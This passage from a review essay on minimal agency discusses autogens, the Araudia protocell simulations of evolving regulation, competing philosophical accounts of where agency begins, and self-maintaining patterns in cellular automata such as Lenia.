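Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, observe that self-organising processes tend to bring themselves to an end, because a self-organised flow runs down the difference that drives it faster than a disorganised one would. Bénard cells, for example, last only while a heater keeps restoring the temperature difference that they run down. Such a process cannot preserve the conditions it depends on, so something has to limit it. If the system is to produce that limit itself, it needs at least two processes, each of which supplies what the other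 lacks. Deacon and García-Valdecasas propose linking the processes through a substance that is a waste product of one and a necessary ingredient of the other.

This is a good argument that one self-organising process of the usual kind isn't enough. It doesn't cover single processes that limit themselves, such as the growth of a virus shell, which stops when the shell has all its faces. Deacon and colleagues reply that such a shell is stable only because it has reached equilibrium. But an inert autogen is stable for much the same reason. It differs from the virus shell because its contents can make a new shell if the old one breaks.

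The claim that two processes suffice is less secure. The autogen combines kinetic control by the catalysts with spatial control by the shell, and over a full cycle it comes close to closure of constraints. But the two functions alternate, and the shell acts mostly while catalysis has stopped. During that time the autogen persists as a crystal does, without using energy or replacing any of its parts.

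Deacon and colleagues see this as a strength, because the autogen can survive when its supplies fail. A dormant bacterial spore can too, and we don't say that it has stopped being alive. But a dormant spore does little, as does a closed autogen, so if the autogen acts at all, it does so while it is open.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas treat the autogen's closed state as a target. They contrast sugar dissolving in tea, which stops changing only when it can spread no further, with a target-directed process, which stops because of limits inside the system. Having a target gives the autogen a standard of success, because it can fail to close again if there are too few raw materials or a faulty molecule has joined the set.

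### A shell that opens in the right place

Deacon and colleagues say that even the simple autogen regulates itself. They define regulation as behaviour that keeps a system within the range where it can persist, and they identify the regulator as the relation between the two processes rather than any molecule. They stress that this relation survives while the autogen is inert and after all its molecules have been replaced. Bich and colleagues would not accept this as regulation, because the relation is just the way the catalysts and the shell fit together, not a dedicated part that adjusts them.

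Their second design comes closer. The simple autogen breaks open at random, often where there are no raw materials for its catalysts to use. In the second design, raw materials in the water can attach loosely to the outside of the shell, which becomes more fragile as more of them attach. The autogen would then be more likely to open where it could rebuild itself.

An autogen could gain a large advantage from a shell that breaks more readily in water with enough raw materials. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an autogen spends a tenth of its time in such water. If its shell breaks at random, a tenth of the breaks happen there. If the shell breaks nine times as readily there as elsewhere, half of the breaks happen there. Deacon and colleagues expect autogens with sensitive shells to leave more descendants than those without.

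This shell meets most of the five requirements for regulation. The autogen makes it, a specific outside change triggers it, and it switches the autogen from inert to active when conditions suit activity. It also responds without the autogen making more shell molecules. A molecule that merely resembled a raw material might attach to the shell and open it in water that contains no raw materials, so the autogen could respond wrongly, as *E. coli* does to IPTG.

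The shell poses a difficulty because it isn't a separate regulator. The same molecules hold the catalysts in and respond to the surroundings, as with the enzyme that has a built-in inhibitory site. Still, the sensitive autogen changes its exchange with the environment to its own benefit, through a structure it has built. If an agent needs no dedicated regulator, the sensitive autogen is a better candidate for minimal agency than the droplet.

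The autogen is also more hypothetical. Deacon and colleagues call it "only conceptual", though they think chemists could probably make one because both catalytic sets and self-assembling shells are well understood. Much depends on whether a shell would enclose enough of the right catalysts before they drifted away, and Deacon and colleagues give no rates for estimating this. The sensitive shell requires a further coincidence, since the molecules that feed the catalysts must also weaken the shell.

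They also imagine an autogen with something like a genome. Energy-carrying molecules would link into a chain inside the closed shell, and the catalysts would attach along it in a certain order. When the shell opened, catalysts that needed to work together would leave the chain at about the same time, which would reduce wasteful reactions. The three authors call this scenario fanciful and offer it only to illustrate how a single molecule could come to control a whole network.

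### Letting regulation evolve

The autogen's sensitive shell was designed, so it leaves open whether anything like a regulator would arise by itself. Several of the autonomy theorists, including Ruiz-Mirazo, Bich and Moreno, have investigated this with a simulation program called Araudia (Shirt-Ediss, Ferrero-Fernández and colleagues, 2025, *Modelling the prebiotic origins of regulation and agency in evolving protocell ecologies*).

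The simulated protocells live in a well-stirred tank. Nutrients flow in, and the outflow carries away protocells at random, so a type that grows too slowly dies out. Each protocell contains "enzymes" that both import and process nutrients. A type's net gain from feeding, *λ*, is

$$\lambda = \sum_n E_n\,\frac{c_n}{1+c_n}\,\Delta v_n \;-\; R \;-\; \sum_n E_n e_n$$

For each nutrient *n*, *c* is its concentration in the tank, *E* is the amount of the enzyme that imports it, *Δv* is how much growth the protocell gets from it, and *e* is the cost of keeping a unit of the enzyme. *R* is a fixed cost of self-maintenance. The population then changes at the rate

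$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = p\,(g\lambda - \mu)$$

where *p* is the concentration of that type of protocell, *τ* is time, *g* converts the gain into growth and *μ* is the rate at which the tank drains. A protocell can afford only a limited amount of enzyme, so having more for one nutrient means having less for the other.

In one set of runs, a protocell's enzyme levels stayed fixed throughout its life. They could change only when a division produced a slightly altered daughter. In the other set, each protocell also had a small artificial neural network that could raise or lower its enzymes:

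$$\frac{1}{k_\tau}\frac{dE_n}{d\tau} = N_n(E,c) - k_nE_n$$

The network, *N*, takes in the protocell's enzyme levels and the nutrient concentrations outside and sets how fast the protocell makes each enzyme. The last term is the enzyme's decay, and *k* with the subscript *τ* sets how quickly the protocell responds. The full equation also keeps the enzymes within budget. The network started out switched off, and nobody trained it. Its connections changed at random when protocells divided, and the altered protocells spread or died out depending on how well they grew.

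Most runs of the simplest case began with 100 identical protocells that could eat either of two equally good nutrients. The supply of each nutrient either stayed at 200 units or rose and fell between 40 and 200, with one at its highest when the other was at its lowest. Slow cycles took 2.5 million time units, medium cycles 250,000 and fast cycles 25,000.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a protocell could gain by regulating its enzymes. Suppose a protocell can make 60 units of enzyme, and each unit yields 1 unit of growth from a plentiful nutrient or half a unit from a scarce one. A protocell that divides its enzymes equally between the two nutrients grows by 45 units (30 plus 15), while one that switches them all to the plentiful nutrient grows by 60. If both nutrients are plentiful, each protocell grows by 60 and switching brings no benefit.

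### When the regulators won

Shirt-Ediss and colleagues repeated the test with two types of protocell that fed on each other's waste, and again with two types that fed on waste but could also compete for a nutrient. The table gives the results for protocells that could evolve regulation.

| Nutrient supply | One type | Two types that feed each other | Two types that also compete |
|---|---|---|---|
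| Constant | No working regulator | No working regulator | No working regulator |
| Slow cycle | Adapted through new variants | Adapted through new variants; the network responded wrongly | Adapted through new variants |
| Medium cycle | Partly working regulator, in bursts | Regulation and new variants together | Did not survive |
| Fast cycle | Working regulator, in bursts | Mainly regulation, in bursts | Did not survive |

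In slow cycles, the population could adapt to the changing supply through evolution alone. Without the network, a lasting new variant arose about every 25,000 time units, or a hundred times per slow cycle, ten times per medium cycle and once per fast cycle. Ten variants were too few to track the supply, and in the single-type runs these protocells kept some of both enzymes instead. A regulator became useful when the supply changed faster than the population could evolve.

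Protocells with a network didn't compete directly with those without one, and the two sets of runs differed in more than regulation. A protocell with a network had 45 features that could change instead of 4, so lasting variants arose about five times as often. Faster evolution alone might therefore explain the better tracking of nutrients. To separate the effect of regulation from that of faster evolution, the researchers took single types from late in a run, put 100 copies of each in a new tank and switched off all further variation. The type from the fast cycle still adjusted its enzymes to the nutrient supply. The one from the medium cycle followed the nutrients in only one direction, and the one from the slow cycle didn't respond.

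Araudia's *Illustrative Demos*, part of the program's documentation, describes another test of this kind, in which nutrients switched abruptly between high and low. Regulation appeared after about 850,000 time units. A type taken later from the tank still switched its enzymes when the nutrients rose and fell smoothly, so it had not merely adapted to one pattern of supply.

Regulators competed with non-regulators within a run and didn't always win. Even after a good regulator had evolved, a non-regulator sometimes displaced it for a time, so regulation came in bursts. In the third case, regulation didn't appear quickly enough to save the protocells from faster cycles, and one of the two types collapsed. According to the documentation, regulation does not evolve in every simulation.

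### Are the simulated protocells agents?

Shirt-Ediss and colleagues call switching between nutrients a rudimentary form of agency. The regulating protocells model asymmetry well because they change how readily each nutrient enters, as *E. coli* does when it makes more of its lactose transporter. But regulation can also fail, as in one of the slow cycles, when a network lowered the enzyme for a nutrient just when that nutrient was available.

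The model mostly assumes the constitutive organisation. It has no membrane chemistry, and a protocell that grows enough divides and passes on its features. The model assumes even more about the regulator, which the protocell makes and runs without using any resources. Shirt-Ediss and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. If regulation used resources, it would presumably have to bring a larger benefit before it spread. The simulation also can't show how a protocell would come to produce a regulator whose activity doesn't depend on how fast it is produced, because the program supplies one from the start and evolution only adjusts its connections.

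The results bear on why a very small system might need a regulator. These protocells have only two nutrients to manage, few enough for a simple network to coordinate, yet regulation still helped when conditions changed quickly and in a regular pattern. But the simulation compared regulated protocells only with ones whose enzyme levels stayed fixed for life. A real protocell might have enzymes that became more active when their own nutrient was plentiful, with no separate regulator. Such a protocell might have done just as well in the fast cycles.

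## Other accounts of where agency begins, and whether it explains anything

The autonomy theorists judge a droplet or a protocell by how it produces and controls itself. Other accounts give self-production a smaller role or none, so they draw the line around agency elsewhere. Three simple cases show the differences: a thermostat that controls a heater, the six-unit DNA strand that links two shorter pieces into a copy of itself, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Only the bacterium is an agent under the organisational definition.

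### Modelling the surroundings

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti define an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. They want a definition that physicists could use, for example in interpreting quantum mechanics, where it can matter what counts as an observer. They think Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions are too strict for this purpose.

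"Modelling" here requires only that a system sort incoming information into categories and that the sorting affect what it does next. More complex agents have models that feed back on one another. Others also store past patterns and weigh them before responding, and the most complex can work through situations they have never met.

A thermostat seems to qualify at the lowest level because it sorts the room's temperature into "too cold" and "warm enough" and switches the heater accordingly. A thermometer would not qualify, because its reading doesn't affect what it does afterwards. The DNA strand is harder to place. Once a three-unit piece has bound to one half of it, only the other half is free, so what the strand has already bound affects what it can bind next. Barzegar and colleagues don't discuss thermostats or the strand, but they accept that even a single electron could be an agent if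 it sorted its interactions by position and spin. It would be hard to exclude the strand by that standard.

They deny that this makes everything an agent. Their notion of agency excludes anything without internal structure, unlike the physicist Carlo Rovelli's, which covers any interacting system. But they also say that whether a thing has internal structure depends on the theory we use to describe it. An atom is a candidate for agency if we treat it as a collection of particles, but not as a single unit.

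This flexibility may suit physics, but it makes the account a poor guide to where agency begins. If we can change an atom's status by redescribing it, no experiment on the atom could settle whether it is an agent. Barzegar and colleagues also suggest that their agents are a subclass of the autonomous systems that Barandiaran and colleagues describe. That can't be right if an electron counts as an agent, because an electron does not maintain itself through a network of processes.

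### Control inside a hierarchy

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, start from goal-directedness, which they find in many things that are not agents. A goal-directed system returns to its path after a disturbance and can find it from different starting points. They explain both abilities by a larger structure that surrounds and guides the system, which they call a field. A dung beetle, for example, carries its ball of dung away from the pile, where other beetles might steal it, and uses polarised light in the sky to keep a straight course. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

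For Babcock and McShea, agency is guidance that happens within a system. They count a rock falling down a well as goal-directed, though only minimally, since gravity guides it to the bottom. The rock has next to no agency because nothing inside it guides anything else inside it. Unlike a swimmer carried out by a strong current, someone who swims away from the shore to escape noisy children controls the journey, because large patterns of activity in their brain direct smaller motor centres, which in turn direct the muscles.

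Agency therefore comes in degrees, which roughly follow the number and depth of these internal levels. A bacterium has some, a beetle more and a human more still. Even a hurricane has a little, because its rotation directs the eye and eye wall within it. Babcock and McShea don't discuss thermostats or replicating molecules, but the DNA strand has so little internal structure that it presumably belongs with the rock. A thermostat on its own has hardly any levels either. But if we count the room and heater as part of the system, a large body of air directs a small device inside it, and the whole might have some agency.

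The most surprising consequence of Babcock and McShea's account is that a bacterium has more agency in uniform water than in a food gradient, even though it will eventually starve without the gradient. They reach this conclusion because the food in a gradient partly controls where the cell goes, whereas in uniform water only the cell's own parts do. They also accept that covering a beetle's eyes increases its agency. They regard this as a strength of their account, because it allows that organisms do best by giving up some agency to make use of their surroundings.

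But this measures independence from outside influence, which is different from acting. The sugar affects the cell's swimming only through receptors and signalling proteins that the cell has built. A mutant without receptors would be freer of the gradient only because it had lost a means of control. The interactional asymmetry condition handles this better because it allows for such influence.

### The gap between a system and its description

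Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, start from the worry that an observer can describe almost any regulator as if it had aims. The Watt governor kept steam engines at a steady speed using spinning weights, which swung outwards and closed the steam valve as the engine sped up. Mathematicians can describe even this device as drawing inferences, though the observer supplies the model behind those inferences.

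Horibe and Suzuki distinguish agents from systems that can merely be described as agents by looking for a loop with two parts. In "internal coarse-graining", the system itself condenses many microscopic details into a few large-scale variables. In "downward causation", those variables constrain the microscopic details without breaking any physical law. In a bacterium, for example, the amount of CheY carrying a phosphate group condenses the activity of many receptors and constrains how the flagella turn.

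Let $V_t$ be the state of the large-scale variables at time *t*, and let $F_S$ be the rule by which the system's own organisation tends to change them. The state that the system "anticipates" at a later time *t′* is then

$$V^{\text{ant}}_{t'} = F_S(V_t)$$

Noise or a change in the environment may produce a different state, $V_{t'}$. The difference between the two states is the *internal gap*, which prompts the system to correct itself. For example, bacteria usually swim toward sugars and amino acids, but swim away from concentrations high enough to upset their acidity or water balance. The *external gap* is the difference between $F_S$ and $F_O$, the rule in an observer's "as-if" model.

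Horibe and Suzuki classify bacteria as minimal agents and humans as maximal ones. They exclude the Watt governor because its weights are coupled directly to the valve and do not condense any information. A thermostat would presumably fail for the same reason, and the DNA strand has no obvious large-scale variable that could control the rest of it.

Horibe and Suzuki's reason for excluding the governor is weak. The position of its weights does condense a great deal of detail, because it reflects the overall speed of a heavy engine, whatever each molecule of steam is doing. A better reason is that engineers chose the speed it maintains. Horibe and Suzuki do distinguish systems that generate their own constraints from those that people have designed to meet an outside objective, but relying on that distinction means the gap no longer determines which systems are agents. They note that the biochemical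 network behind *E. coli*'s steering is mathematically equivalent to an optimal strategy for climbing gradients. An observer's model can therefore fit the cell's steering very closely, and they would still call the cell an agent because of how its constraints arise, which is close to the autonomy theorists' own criterion.

They propose testing for agency by changing a system's conditions and seeing whether it reorganises itself in ways that no fixed model would predict. Their clearest examples come from evolution. When *E. coli* gets warmer, it turns down genes for respiration, because warmth tends to come before a lack of oxygen in its usual surroundings. When experimenters reversed this relation, the bacteria evolved a weaker link between the two. Fruit flies bred in darkness for 1,400 generations acquired mutations that disabled genes for light receptors. In both cases the lineage changed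 rather than the individual organism, as happened when Spiegelman's RNA adapted to a drug, so if this kind of reorganisation were evidence of agency, it would also be evidence that the RNA had agency.

### Anticipation

The bacterium's response to warmth also illustrates López-Díaz and Gershenson's central idea, that an agent acts in light of what may happen next. The warmed cell prepares for an oxygen shortage instead of only reacting once the oxygen runs out. They distinguish this kind of agency from three other properties that people often confuse with it. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

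| Property | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the constraints that make it up, while exchanging matter with its surroundings | A cell replaces its worn-out enzymes |
| Goal-directedness | Tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive | A cell recovers from a shortage of food |
| Agency | Changes its exchange with the environment in anticipation of possible futures | A warmed bacterium prepares for a lack of oxygen |
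| Open-endedness | Rebuilds what it can sense and do, and the norms that define its future survival | Organisms acquire a new sense, and with it new things to seek and avoid |

These properties can't all be ranked in a single order. López-Díaz and Gershenson start from the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's diagram of how a cell makes and assembles its parts. They delete relations from it to get simpler organisations, down to basic reaction networks. One organisation ranks above another if it has all the other's relations and more. Some pairs can't be ranked because each organisation has a relation the other lacks.

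They then add time to the diagram, because a cell's constraints act, decay and get replaced at different speeds. They argue that a closed organisation unfolding in time already has a primitive kind of anticipation. This is the most doubtful step in the theory. A cell that replaces its enzymes at a constant rate does avoid a future shortage, but it would do the same whatever was about to happen. If that counted as anticipation, every autonomous system would be an agent, and the first and third properties would be hard to tell apart. The theory separates them by also requiring that anticipation selectively change how the system deals with its surroundings.

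A thermostat doesn't qualify because it doesn't regenerate its own parts and someone else sets its norm. The DNA strand doesn't regenerate its constraints either. A bacterium qualifies if its behaviour is anticipatory, and *E. coli*'s steering arguably is, since a rising concentration usually means more food ahead. Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacteria are a less clear case, because they tend to stay where they are well fed, which is a response to their current condition. Even if they built their own membranes and motors, they might be autonomous and goal-directed without being agents. Anticipation is therefore a stricter requirement than changing an exchange to one's own benefit.

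López-Díaz and Gershenson want experiments to be able to refute a claim of agency, and propose a provisional set of signs to look for:

- *Semantic closure*: the system's symbols help to build the machinery that interprets them, as genes encode proteins that read genes.
- *Measurement-control complementarity*: what the system measures and what it controls work together.
- *Anticipatory modulation*: the system adjusts its exchange with the environment in light of possible futures.
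- *Affordance reconstruction*: the system changes which opportunities for action its surroundings offer it.
- *Syntactic open-endedness*: the system can keep forming new arrangements of its symbols.
- *Viability-corrected skill acquisition*: the system acquires skills and corrects them by their effect on its survival.

Anticipatory modulation bears most directly on whether an autonomous system is also an agent. One could test for it by separating a cue from what usually follows, such as by warming bacteria while keeping oxygen plentiful. If the bacteria still turned down their respiration genes, they would be responding to the cue. A change that came only after oxygen fell would count against anticipation. A positive result would not show whether the cell predicts anything or has only inherited a fixed link between warmth and the activity of those genes.

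They criticise Moreno and Mossio for treating agency as a basic feature of life, and place Barandiaran and colleagues among those who identify agency with robust self-stabilisation. Neither description seems fair, because Moreno and Mossio describe the organisation that produces agency, and Barandiaran and colleagues require norms that come from the system itself.

### Does agency explain anything?

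DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, doubt that biologists need the concept of agency. They mainly criticise the view, which they attribute to the biologist Sonia Sultan, the philosopher Denis Walsh and others, that organisms pursue goals in a way that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that mechanisms and selection together leave nothing for agency to explain. Signalling molecules and cell growth explain how a wound heals, and selection explains why animals have mechanisms that heal wounds. Adding that the animal heals because it is an agent doesn't help us predict anything further, such as when healing will fail.

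Their case rests partly on the difficulty of identifying goals from behaviour. Multicellular organisms tend towards death from many starting points and despite disturbances, but death isn't their goal. Males of *Antechinus*, a group of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they suffer internal bleeding and die soon after the breeding season, while males that researchers keep from mating live longer. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that we can tell whether this behaviour is adaptive only by finding out whether males that behave this way leave more offspring, not by looking at what it does to the animal.

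They also object to the claim that the organism "as a whole" controls its parts. Testing this would require changing the whole without changing any part, which is impossible. One can change a cell's voltage and see how this affects its ion channels, which is a real case of a higher level influencing a lower one, but calling the voltage an agent adds nothing to the explanation.

Their more specific challenge concerns the lac operon, which they describe as a system with two stable states. They point out that Bénard cells in a heated liquid can also switch between patterns, and ask why, if the operon's switching shows agency, the Bénard cells' switching doesn't.

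Autonomy theorists can answer that a bacterium builds a repressor that controls other parts, and that a decoy such as IPTG can trigger it when no lactose is present. The heated liquid builds nothing comparable. This distinction rests on mechanism, so DiFrisco and Gawne could accept it and still decline to use the word "agency". They take roughly this view of Kauffman and of Moreno and Mossio, who they say define agency through cellular processes that can be explained without invoking agency.

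*Antechinus* is a harder case for autonomy theorists. If norms come only from self-maintenance, the male fails by his own standard when he mates, because he dies soon afterwards. Saborido and colleagues extend functions across generations, which would allow mating to count as a success. But the standard would then belong to something larger than the male, and autonomy theorists were supposed to base an individual's agency on its own norms.

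In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball defends agency as a name for something that needs explaining. He compares it to melting. We can explain melting as thermal motion overcoming the bonds between water molecules, but it is still true that the ice melts. He thinks DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a rival theory when it is a phenomenon. He also argues that natural selection gives organisms goals but doesn't explain how they pursue them. For example, we can know that hunger is adaptive without knowing what produces it or what a hungry animal will do.

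This is a good defence of agency as something real, but it does not offer agency as a rival explanation to mechanism. Agency also has no agreed measure, whereas melting has a measurable temperature. Ball's own example shows how easily people see agency where there is none. He says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues a bacterium as truly as a fox pursues a hare, but a phage cannot swim and drifts until it touches a cell. DiFrisco and Gawne had warned of this tendency, citing a 1944 experiment in which people watched a film of moving triangles and a circle and described the shapes as chasing or helping one another. Ball replies that the viewers were right to detect agency but put it in the wrong place, because the film's makers had designed the movements to tell a story.

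Some of the disagreement is about words. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports Sultan's reply that she and her colleagues mean the outcomes of natural processes, with no conscious desire or intention. In the same essay, the philosopher Samir Okasha says "agency" often seems to be just a fancy synonym for the ability to respond differently in different conditions. The researcher Henry Potter thinks turning agency into a scientific concept will require ways to measure its different dimensions. The essay concedes that no theory of agency can yet support a research programme.

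The idea of a goal may still have practical uses. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, observe that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and take less computation. Goal-based explanations can also suggest hypotheses about how something works. Neither use requires agency to be a cause in addition to the mechanism.

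### Fulda's dilemma

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, holds that an account of agency must show where agents fit into the world of physical causes, and that the concept of agency explains something that causes alone do not. He argues that the organisational account does only the first and Walsh's ecological account only the second.

The organisational account identifies an agent's goal with maintaining itself. Fulda objects that "the cell would die without food" states only a causal dependence. To explain an action by a goal, we also have to know what the agent would have done if circumstances had been different. A cheetah chasing a gazelle, for instance, would turn left if the gazelle jumped left. He adds that an animal can fail to catch an insect and still survive, so failing to reach a goal differs from failing to stay alive.

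This last objection has less force against Barandiaran and Egbert's version, which measures how much help a system in danger would need and so allows for degrees of failure. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a well-fed animal that misses one insect is in no danger, and their measure would record no failure.

On Walsh's account, an agent pursues its goals by drawing on a repertoire of possible responses in ways that suit its affordances, the features of its surroundings that help or hinder it. For example, glucose affords nourishment to a bacterium that can digest it. Walsh defines goals, repertoires and affordances in terms of one another. He treats agency as a property of the organism and its surroundings together, without appealing to what happens inside the organism.

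Fulda argues that a mechanism explains how a bacterium swims towards glucose, but not why another response would have replaced this one if the pathway had failed or conditions had been different. On the ecological account, the bacterium swims as it does because reaching the glucose requires it.

*E. coli* only partly fits this description. It changes course when the gradient changes, but a model of its receptors predicts that as well. A mutant without CheY has no other response to make up for the loss, and IPTG still triggers the wrong response. We can explain these failures from the mechanism, whereas if we reasoned from the goal we would expect success. The advantage of explaining by goals is breadth, since a cheetah, an amoeba and a white blood cell can share the same pattern of pursuit even though their mechanisms differ greatly.

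Fulda bases his solution on this breadth and compares agency to viscosity. Honey, water and milk all resist flowing, and physicists can study this resistance without tracking the molecules that cause it. A substance is gold, however, only if its atoms have the right number of protons. According to Fulda, the autonomy theorists treat agency like gold and define it by internal organisation. He would instead identify agents by their behaviour, as Walsh does, and then use closure of constraints to explain how organisms produce that behaviour, not to define agency.

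Behaviour alone doesn't exclude enough systems from agency. Fulda says that thermostats and guided missiles have only derivative goals, because designers chose them. But the ecological definition of a goal depends only on the end a system tends to reach and how flexibly it reaches it, and a missile that follows a dodging target tends to reach its end and does so flexibly. To exclude the missile, we have to know where its goal came from, which we can't learn from its behaviour. Fulda also gives protein folding as an example of agency within cells, because a protein settles into efficient shapes and can fail to do so. If that is enough for agency, an RNA strand that folds into a working catalyst seems to qualify too.

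### Where the accounts differ

Some of the verdicts below are explicit, and others follow from the definitions.

| Account | Thermostat | DNA strand | Bacterium | Does agency come in degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Not in the definition, which applies to one interaction at a time |
| Barzegar and colleagues | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes, by complexity of the model |
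| Babcock and McShea | Very little | Very little | Yes, and more without a food gradient | Yes, by number and depth of internal levels |
| Horibe and Suzuki | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, minimally | Yes, once the basic conditions hold |
| López-Díaz and Gershenson | No | No | Yes, if it anticipates | In several respects, without a single scale |
| Walsh, as Fulda presents him | No, but the definition alone doesn't exclude it | Unclear | Yes | There are borderline cases |

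Everyone in this debate can agree that a bacterium's path depends on both its machinery and its surroundings, but they disagree about whether its internal organisation is part of what makes it an agent. Suppose an engineer built a microscopic swimmer that followed sugar just as *E. coli* does, but ran on a battery and maintained none of its parts. The two would be alike if judged by behaviour alone. On the organisational account, only the bacterium would be an agent, because the sugar makes no difference to whether the machine continues to exist. Grouping the two together makes sense for predicting where they will gather, but not for explaining why the sugar matters to the bacterium.

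DiFrisco and Gawne object to treating agency as a matter of degree, since nobody explains the evolution of flight by saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little. This is a fair warning against finding traces of agency in everything, but agency could have a threshold and still vary above it, just as birds that fly can fly well or badly. A single scale of agency is harder to defend. A moving droplet changes its surroundings by swimming but builds almost nothing, while a protocell might build most of its parts and never move. Neither is clearly closer to being an agent, which favours López-Díaz and Gershenson's partial ordering over a simple count of levels.

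The accounts also differ in how far evidence could count against them. The organisational account is fairly open to such evidence. If a cell turned out not to produce the parts that steer it, or if its steering did nothing to maintain it, the cell's movement would not count as agency. An ecological claim would be weakened if an organism had other ways of reaching its supposed goal but never used them when the usual way was blocked. It is harder to see what could refute a claim that an atom is an agent under one description and not under another.

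Experiments could not settle all of the dispute. DiFrisco and Gawne explain goals in simple organisms by past selection, so they would presumably agree with Millikan that a cell a chemist had just assembled has no goals. Autonomy theorists would disagree, but both sides would use the same mechanism to predict where the cell swims.

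## Patterns and programs inside computers

Researchers can simulate candidates for minimal agency that chemists cannot yet make, and can inspect every part of them. In most of the simulations described so far, including the Araudia protocells, the programmers decided in advance what counted as an individual. Other simulations start with only low-level rules, so any individual has to form by itself. If it maintains itself and responds to its surroundings, it may meet the criteria for agency within the simulated world.

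### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding a value, with a rule that sets every cell's next value from its present value and those of its neighbours. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is either alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. This rule produces patterns such as the glider, a group of five live cells that re-forms one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

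Most patterns in the Game of Life are fragile. A square of four live cells, called a block, lasts forever if nothing touches it. But each of its cells has three live neighbours, and a fourth would kill that cell. Of the 4,096 possible combinations of live and dead cells in the twelve positions around the block, only the one with all twelve dead leaves the whole block alive at the next step. If a single live cell touches a corner, the block immediately becomes a five-cell pattern and never changes back.

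Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024), in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, argue that minimal non-biological systems like these cannot modulate their relation to the environment. Such a system affects the cells around it, but in principle only as wind erodes a rock. They would look for asymmetry in what determines the system's next state. If many surroundings lead to the same next state, the system's present state contributes more to the outcome. The block does badly on this test because 4,095 of the 4,096 combinations of surrounding cell states damage it.

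Resistance to outside influence can't be enough for agency, since a rock has a lot of it. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands treat it only as a first condition, for systems that already maintain themselves. Their doubt about modulation seems right for the glider. It meets new cells as it moves, but while it remains a glider it has only one way of moving, so it can't change how it meets them.

### Patterns that survive collisions

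Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, looked for sturdier patterns in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. Each Lenia cell holds a number between 0 and 1. In outline, the value *a* of a cell changes at each step according to

$$a_{t+1} = \left[\,a_t + \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,G_i(K_i * a_t)\right]_0^1$$

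Each of the ten rules takes a weighted sum of the values around the cell, with the weights given by *K*. A growth function, *G*, then turns the sum into an increase or decrease. The factor *w* sets how much each rule counts, and the brackets mean the result cannot go below 0 or above 1. The ten rules are controlled by 132 parameters.

The researchers added obstacles where no pattern can grow. A pattern can't detect an obstacle from a distance, and the obstacle affects it only by deforming it. Moving patterns that people had found by hand in Lenia often died when they hit one.

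Random settings seldom produce a moving pattern, so the researchers used a directed search for both the parameters and a starting pattern 40 cells square:

1. The program tries 40 random settings and records where each pattern ends up.
2. It picks a target position, usually a little further away than any pattern has reached.
3. It takes the earlier setting that came closest to the target and adjusts it by gradient descent. This method calculates how small changes to the setting would alter the mismatch between the final pattern and a disc at the target, then makes changes that reduce the mismatch.
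4. It tests the new setting with 20 arrangements of obstacles, records the result and returns to the second step.

Each search repeated the last three steps 120 times. The near half of the training grid was clear, and the far half had eight randomly placed obstacles. Early targets therefore only required a pattern to hold together and move, but later ones also required it to survive collisions.

The researchers ran ten such searches and compared them with random searches that used the same number of simulations. A pattern passed the main test if it survived at least 95 per cent of 50 runs, each with 24 obstacles and lasting 2,000 steps. The patterns had trained for only 50 steps at a time.

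| | Directed search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | About 117,000 | About 117,000 |
| Settings produced | 1,600 | 117,000 |
| Stable moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Patterns that passed the obstacle test | 261 | 20 |

Nine of the ten directed searches found at least one pattern that passed. The ten best patterns also did well in conditions that were not part of their training. They nearly always survived among 48 obstacles, and they kept their form when cells updated at random times instead of all together. Fast-moving obstacles and heavy noise were more dangerous.

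Several patterns under the same rules could share a grid without merging, although each had been trained alone. Occasionally two collided and formed a third, which moved among the obstacles as they did. The search had not selected for reproduction. The researchers think reproduction happens when a pattern regrowing after hitting a wall gains extra material from another pattern.

### What the patterns have and lack

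Hamon and colleagues call a pattern a sensorimotor agent if it forms its own body, maintains itself as an individual and behaves functionally in its environment. These conditions are close to those of Barandiaran and colleagues, and there is a reasonable case that the patterns meet both sets.

Individuality is the easiest criterion to grant, since nobody drew the patterns' boundaries and the patterns re-form after damage. They also show some interactional asymmetry. When an obstacle deforms a pattern, the new shape sends it in another direction, which changes what it meets next. A billiard ball also changes direction in a collision, but the pattern turns while rebuilding its shape. If it fails to rebuild, it disintegrates, which gives it a simple standard of success.

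It's harder to find several kinds of function in the pattern. Every cell follows the same rules, and nobody has shown that different regions channel different processes that the others depend on. There is also no sign of a separate regulator, and Hamon and colleagues stress that no central unit makes decisions. When they erased part of a pattern by hand, with no obstacle nearby, the pattern regrew and changed direction. The damage seems to cause the turn as it spreads through the pattern, so Bich and colleagues would call this dynamic stability.

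They didn't specifically test for a regulator. One could look for a region whose removal left the pattern intact and moving but unable to turn away from obstacles. Without such a region, the patterns could be agents only if agency doesn't require a part dedicated to changing how the agent interacts with its environment.

### Habits that keep themselves going

A pattern of behaviour may also maintain itself, even if the body that carries it out does not. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) compare a habit to a path across grass. Walking wears down the grass, which makes the next person more likely to go the same way, but the grass grows back if people stop walking there.

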